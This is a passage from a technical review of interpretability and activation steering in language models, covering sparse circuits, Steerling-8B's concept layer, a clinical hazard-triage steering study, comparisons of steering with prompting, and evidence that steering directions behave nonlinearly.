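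To find the part of a model responsible for a task, the researchers fixed as many internal values at their averages as they could without hurting performance on the task. On 20 simple coding tasks, the remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss. One circuit uses nine connections to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark. In this circuit, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another distinguishes single from double marks. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark, then copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string.

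The sparse models are easier to read, but they need 100 to 1,000 times more compute than ordinary models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. The researchers think they will probably never reach the frontier. Making a model sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making it larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both, but the researchers have had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

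The overhead probably differs because each design makes a different amount of the computation readable. Steerling structures only the last step before the output and lets a residual bypass the concepts. The parity bottlenecks of Mack and colleagues restrict the input to every feedforward block and raise training costs by a factor of 8 to 14, and weight sparsity constrains the whole network. The comparison is rough because these designs differ in many other ways, but Steerling's low overhead doesn't suggest that making its 32 lower layers readable would also add little overhead.

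The OpenAI researchers suggest using sparse models to study ordinary ones rather than to replace them. They trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary model, with learned maps that translate hidden states between them. When they changed the sparse model's representation of a quotation mark from double to single and translated the change into the ordinary model, that model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. They propose doing this for a narrow set of important behaviours, such as deception or refusal, which would avoid the need for a sparse model that can do everything.

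## Whether changing a representation corrects behaviour

If a readable representation shows that a model has misread a message, changing the faulty part of the representation should produce a better answer. Researchers have mostly tested whether a change makes the model write about a chosen topic or in a chosen style. Correcting mistakes is harder because the right change differs from case to case and must not spoil answers that were already correct.

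### Adding a direction to a hidden state

Most steering methods add a fixed list of numbers to a hidden state h while the model runs:

h′ = h + γv

Here v is the direction and γ is the strength. The simplest way to find v is to average the hidden states for texts that express a concept, do the same for texts that don't, and subtract the second average from the first. Suppose hidden states have only two numbers, and the averages are (3, 1) for polite replies and (1, 1) for rude ones. Then v is (2, 0), and steering at a strength of 0.5 moves a hidden state of (1.5, 4) to (2.5, 4). Other methods train v so that adding it makes the model more likely to write a set of example responses.

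Steering has no effect if it is too weak and makes the text incoherent if it is too strong. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) used 1.4 million steered texts covering 150 concepts to train a classifier that predicts the outcome from the model's hidden states during its first few steps of writing. On new concepts, the classifier reached a macro-F1 of about 0.7 (a score that combines precision and recall for each kind of outcome, then averages the results; 1 is perfect). That is good enough to speed up the search for a suitable strength, but many of its predictions are still wrong.

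### How Steerling-8B does it

With an ordinary model, v is an estimate that depends on the examples and the method. Madsen and colleagues argue that Steerling-8B is better suited to steering because each concept's embedding is already part of the model. They rescale the embedding to length 1, multiply it by γ, and add it to the hidden state at every masked token, in every layer from a chosen one upward. Nguyen (2026) explains in *Steering Interpretable Language Models* that restricting the change to masked tokens matches the model's training and makes the steering fade as the model fills in the text.

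The same strength can affect some concepts much more than others, so Madsen and colleagues calibrate it:

γ = τ / (the most points the rescaled embedding can add to any token's logit)

Suppose τ is 5. If the football direction at strength 1 adds at most 0.5 points to any logit, it gets a strength of 10. If the finance direction adds at most 0.25, it gets a strength of 20. Either one would then add at most 5 points to any logit if the model applied it once, just before the output weights.

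In practice the model adds the direction at several layers, and the attention and feedforward blocks between those layers transform it, so the total effect could be larger or smaller. The exact predictions that hold for edits to the concept layer don't extend to directions added at lower layers.

To suppress a concept, Madsen and colleagues use a negative γ and also adjust the logits. Subtracting everything a concept contributes would have an odd side effect. A concept lowers the logits of some tokens, so subtracting its contribution raises them. With a concept for academic and commercial publishing, plain subtraction promoted unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints". They therefore subtract only the positive contributions:

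new logit = old logit − s · max(0, a)

where a is the number of points the concept's direction adds to the token and s is the strength of the suppression. If a is 3 for "journal" and −2 for "breakpoints", and s is 1, "journal" loses 3 points and "breakpoints" stays where it was. This adjustment works word by word, so it would also make "journal" less likely in a passage about someone's diary.

Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) presents suppression as a way to fix harmful outputs without retraining the model. When a model produces a harmful output, such as instructions for an explosive device, a developer finds the concepts that contributed to it and suppresses them.

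### Steerling's steering scores

Madsen and colleagues tested steering on 72 randomly chosen concepts. A language model scored each text from 0 to 2 on how strongly it expressed the concept and on how well it was written. They combined the two average scores with the harmonic mean, which is low if either average is low.

| Version of Steerling-8B | Method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
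| After the main run | None | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| After the main run | Concept described in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| After the main run | Steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| After the second run | Steering | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering put more of the concept into the text than prompting did, but the writing was much worse. Steering also often failed for less common concepts, and roughly a third never activated in the concept layer at any strength. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the model's training, which included no injected directions.

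In the second run, they included short periods of training on steering, in which they injected a concept's direction at tokens labelled with that concept and added two losses. The first is the negative logarithm of the concept's activation, which pushes the activation towards 1. The second is the negative logarithm of the total probability the model gives to words typical of the concept. For example, if football words together have a probability of 0.2, this loss is 1.61, and it falls to 0.69 if their probability rises to 0.5.

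In a smaller comparison that isolated its effect, this practice raised the quality score from 0.989 to 1.139 but the concept score only from 1.208 to 1.244. Without the practice, the concept score was already well above the earlier 1.072, so other changes to the training probably account for most of the improvement in that score.

The final score of 1.148 is about equal to what prompting achieved with the older version. Madsen and colleagues don't give a prompting score for the newer version, with which prompting may also do better. Taking the harmonic mean of two averages can also inflate the score. If one text scores 2 for concept and 0 for quality, and another scores 0 and 2, both averages are 1 and so is their harmonic mean, although neither text does well on both measures. When Madsen and colleagues calculated the harmonic mean for each text before averaging, the final model scored 0.963.

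### The triage study

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues tested whether steering could correct models' mistakes in detecting clinical hazards, such as dangerous drug interactions. They gave two models 400 patient messages and notes and asked whether each contained a hazard that required action. Physicians had judged 144 to be hazards and 256 to be benign. Steerling-8B detected 51 of the hazards, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct detected 65.

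For each case, the researchers chose 20 Steerling concepts whose activations differed most between detected and missed hazards, and set those concepts to fixed values between 0 and 1. They report results for the 132 hazards a physician wrote for the study. Steerling had missed 85 of these and detected 47.

They tried three methods on Qwen. In the first, they trained a sparse autoencoder and raised the activations of the 20 features most associated with hazards. In the second, activation patching, they subtracted the average hidden state for missed hazards from the average for detected ones and added the resulting direction at layer 22. In the third, they added a very similar direction, which they call a truthfulness separator vector, at layer 23.

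| Model and change | Missed hazards fixed | Correct detections broken |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling, hazard concepts set to 0 | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling, hazard concepts set to high values from detected cases | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 |
| Steerling, random concepts set to 0 | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen, autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, activation patching at strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
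| Qwen, separator vector at strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, random direction at strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Qwen, separator vector at strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

When the researchers set hazard-related concepts in Steerling to fixed values, zero worked best, so switching the concepts off was better than switching them on. Even so, switching them off broke more detections than it fixed, and the results for hazard concepts did not differ significantly from those for random ones (p = 0.84).

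Steerling could hardly do the task even without steering, flagging 35% of the hazards and 30% of the benign cases. If a model flagged 36% of the physician-written hazards by chance, a second run without steering would "fix" about 30 of the 85 misses and "break" about 30 of the 47 detections. The results for random concepts are close to that. The baseline answers were randomly sampled, and the chosen concepts had an average activation of only about 0.05, so setting them to zero changed very little. Much of what the experiment measured may therefore be how unstable Steerling's answers were.

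The weak baseline isn't surprising, since the triage prompt told a model without instruction tuning to act as a clinical assistant. Nguyen notes that the Steerling-8B released in February was a base model, and Classmethod's hands-on test, *Can You See What's Inside?* (2026), found that it works by completing text.

The researchers also used an early steering interface, which replaces concept activations directly and lacks the calibrated injection that Madsen and colleagues describe. In its documentation, Guide Labs suggested values of 2.0 to amplify a concept and −1.0 to suppress it, which are outside the range the researchers tried. But a value of 1.0 was already 1.6 times the highest activation in any of the 400 cases, so they can't have missed an effect simply because their values were too small.

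Steerling's 33,732 concepts are a general list, although Basu and colleagues describe them as medical. Madsen and colleagues put the medical share at 8%, or about 2,700 concepts. More medical concepts might not have helped, because the chosen concepts were about as active in the hazards Steerling detected (0.053 on average) as in those it missed (0.051). A concept for drug interactions can be equally active whether the model recommends calling a doctor or tells the patient not to worry, so a list of topics may have no entry for the judgement that went wrong.

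The autoencoder result is also weak evidence about autoencoders in general. The researchers trained 16,384 features on 62,662 tokens, fewer than four tokens per feature. An average of 1,455 features were active at each token, although the method is meant to activate only a few. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change, but it is at least as likely that changing 20 features out of more than a thousand had too little effect to detect.

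### The gap between knowing and acting

Basu and colleagues trained a probe on Qwen's hidden states to separate hazards from benign cases. It reached an AUROC of 98.2%, which is the chance that it scores a random hazard higher than a random benign case. Qwen's answers identified only 45% of the hazards, and the researchers call the difference of 53 percentage points a knowledge-action gap.

The two figures measure different things, because a detection rate depends on the chosen cutoff and an AUROC doesn't. Accuracy is a fairer comparison. The probe was right in about 96% of cases and Qwen's answers were right in about 70%, a gap of 26 points.

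The scoring made Qwen look worse than it was. A program searched its answers for phrases such as "call your doctor", but the prompt said that a care coordinator had shared the message, so Qwen often wrote phrases like "contact the patient's healthcare provider" instead. With a broader set of phrases, the number of detected hazards rose from 65 to 105. About half of the 79 misses that the researchers tried to correct were apparently warnings that the program had failed to recognise, and correcting one of those may have changed only its wording.

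The probe's task may also have been easier than it seems. Of the 144 hazards, 132 were cases a physician wrote for the study, while 188 of the 256 benign cases were real patient messages. A detector that only recognised who had written the text would get an AUROC of about 83%. The probe did considerably better, so it must have detected something more than authorship. But it already reached 96% at the first layer, where the model has done little beyond looking up the words. The probe's result is therefore weak evidence that the model had identified which patients were in danger and failed to act on that information.

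A smaller gap remains after these corrections, since Qwen missed 39 hazards even under the broader scoring. At strength 10, the separator vector partly closed the original gap, raising the number of detections from 65 to 80 but leaving 76% of the misses uncorrected. It also outperformed a random direction at strength 5, gaining a net 10 detections while the random direction lost 6. However, the researchers calculated the vector from the same cases they tested it on. The reported results also cover only hazards, so a vector that made Qwen recommend a doctor to everyone would score very well.

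Basu and colleagues suggest using the probe to flag doubtful cases for a person to review. This avoids having to make the model act on its own hidden states, but the probe would first have to work on messages that all come from the same source.

Steering seems to correct mistakes better when they all run in the same direction. Language models, like people, tend to accept an argument if its conclusion is believable, whether or not it follows. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) steered models away from this habit. On English problems, using a score that penalises the bias, steering reached 95.0 for Qwen-2.5-7B, compared with 81.7 for step-by-step prompting and 98.6 for fine-tuning. For Gemma-2-9B, the scores were 98.3, 69.9 and 98.8. Applying the same change to every problem can help here because every error has the same cause. However,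 because steering works by suppressing the content of the text, performance on factual questions fell sharply.

### Steering compared with prompting

Prompting is the obvious alternative to steering and takes much less preparation. *Steerable by Design* (2026) notes that prompting needs a sentence, while the difference-of-means method needs 144 generated examples for each concept.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods on two sizes of Google's Gemma 2. GPT-4o-mini rated how clearly each response expressed the target concept, with 0 for not at all, 1 for partly and 2 for clearly. A language model also rated fluency and relevance to the user's instruction from 0 to 2. The overall score for a response is

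3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

or zero if any of the three is zero. A response that scores 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, and one that expresses the concept perfectly in gibberish gets nothing.

They calculate side effects by subtracting the steered model's score on a test from the unsteered model's. If the model answers 70% of exam questions correctly without steering and 62% with it, the side effect is 0.08. For risks they reverse the scale first, so if steering raises the success rate of attempts to get around the model's safeguards from 10% to 25%, the side effect is 0.15. The topics tested include general knowledge, mathematics, social bias and truthfulness.

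No method of steering either model by altering its hidden states expressed concepts more strongly than prompting without also causing more side effects. One method raised concept expression on the larger model by 1.30 points but worsened the side-effect measures by an average of 0.12. Stronger steering generally did more damage. With prompts in other languages, the steered models often still expressed the concept, but fluency and relevance suffered more. Unlike prompting, steering has an adjustable strength, and users who accept the damage can increase it to get stronger expression than a prompt gives.

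The comparison also depends on how specific the goal is. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, set goals at three levels. A broad goal might be to sound enthusiastic, a more specific one to use celebratory emphasis, and an exact one to include the word "hooray". A judge scored concept, instruction following and fluency from 0 to 4, and the table shows their harmonic mean for Gemma-2-9B, averaged over language, personality and sentiment. (These averages come from the paper's detailed results. Its text gives slightly lower figures for steering at the broad and exact levels.)

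| Method | Broad goal | Manner of expression | Exact wording | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 | 0.81 |
| Prompt without examples | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 | 3.10 |
| Difference of means | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 | 1.98 |
| RePS, a trained direction | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 | 2.56 |

Steering worked as well as prompting for broad goals, but the difference of means had almost no effect on exact wording. This fits the triage results, because corrections usually have specific goals. If a doctor wants the model to tell a particular patient to stop a particular drug, steering it towards caution in general won't necessarily make it do that.

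None of these benchmarks tests whether steering fixes errors, and a prompt explains an answer no better than a steering direction does. But if a concept layer is meant for control, it has to control the model better than prompting does.

### One vector that steers for four tasks

Researchers often take steering as evidence that a direction represents a concept. If adding a direction v makes a model more negative, v seems to mean "negative". This reasoning relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which says that models represent concepts as directions, moving further along a direction gives more of the concept, and adding two directions combines their concepts.

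Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found counterexamples to both claims. He trained a single vector and four strengths so that each strength steers a language model towards a different task. One strength might make the responses negative in tone, while another produces an unrelated behaviour without the negative tone. He also trained two vectors that each steer towards their own task but, when added together, steer towards an unrelated third task.

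A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose later layers respond to a strength α by computing

A = max(0, α) − 2 · max(0, α − 1) + max(0, α − 2)

and produce behaviour A to that degree. A is 1 when α is 1, and 0 when α is 2 or more. If behaviour B follows the same formula with α − 2 in place of α, it peaks when α is 3, where A is zero. The direction never changes, but tripling the strength replaces one behaviour with another. Neural networks contain many steps of this kind.

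Hewitt searched for vectors with this property, so they may be unlike the ones researchers find by averaging hidden states or training autoencoders. He answers this objection by arguing that an average of hidden states is an odd object too, and that trained vectors generally steer better. He invites anyone who thinks the distinction matters to define a "natural" vector precisely. The objection still has some force, because his result shows that such vectors exist, not that they are common. He accepts that some directions may behave linearly.

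Other experiments suggest that nonlinear effects also occur without specially trained vectors. In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) changed individual neurons in a small Llama model to make it translate English into French. Changing some of the neurons predicted to help most made the right word less likely, and the best strength of change for one neuron depended on how strongly another was changed. They then adjusted small sets of neurons together to account for these interactions. Across 12 tasks and three models, changing fewer than 0.1% of the neurons they considered worked better than adding a whole vector and often matched a prompt with ten examples.

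A concept may also take up more than one direction. Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, replace the single vector with a matrix that keeps a share of each direction in the hidden state:

share kept = σ / (σ + c)

where σ measures how strongly the example texts use that direction and c is a constant. With c at 0.01, the matrix keeps 99% of a direction whose σ is 1 and half of one whose σ is 0.01. In tests on sentiment, political leaning and depression, 13% of the outputs were degenerate, compared with 58% when they added a single vector.

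Hewitt's result makes it risky to label a direction based on one successful steering test. A direction that produces football stories at strength 5 might do something else at strength 10, so a label is reliable only over the range of strengths and texts that someone has tested. Steerling's last step avoids this problem because it is linear, but its steering method also injects directions into lower layers, where the network's response may not be linear.
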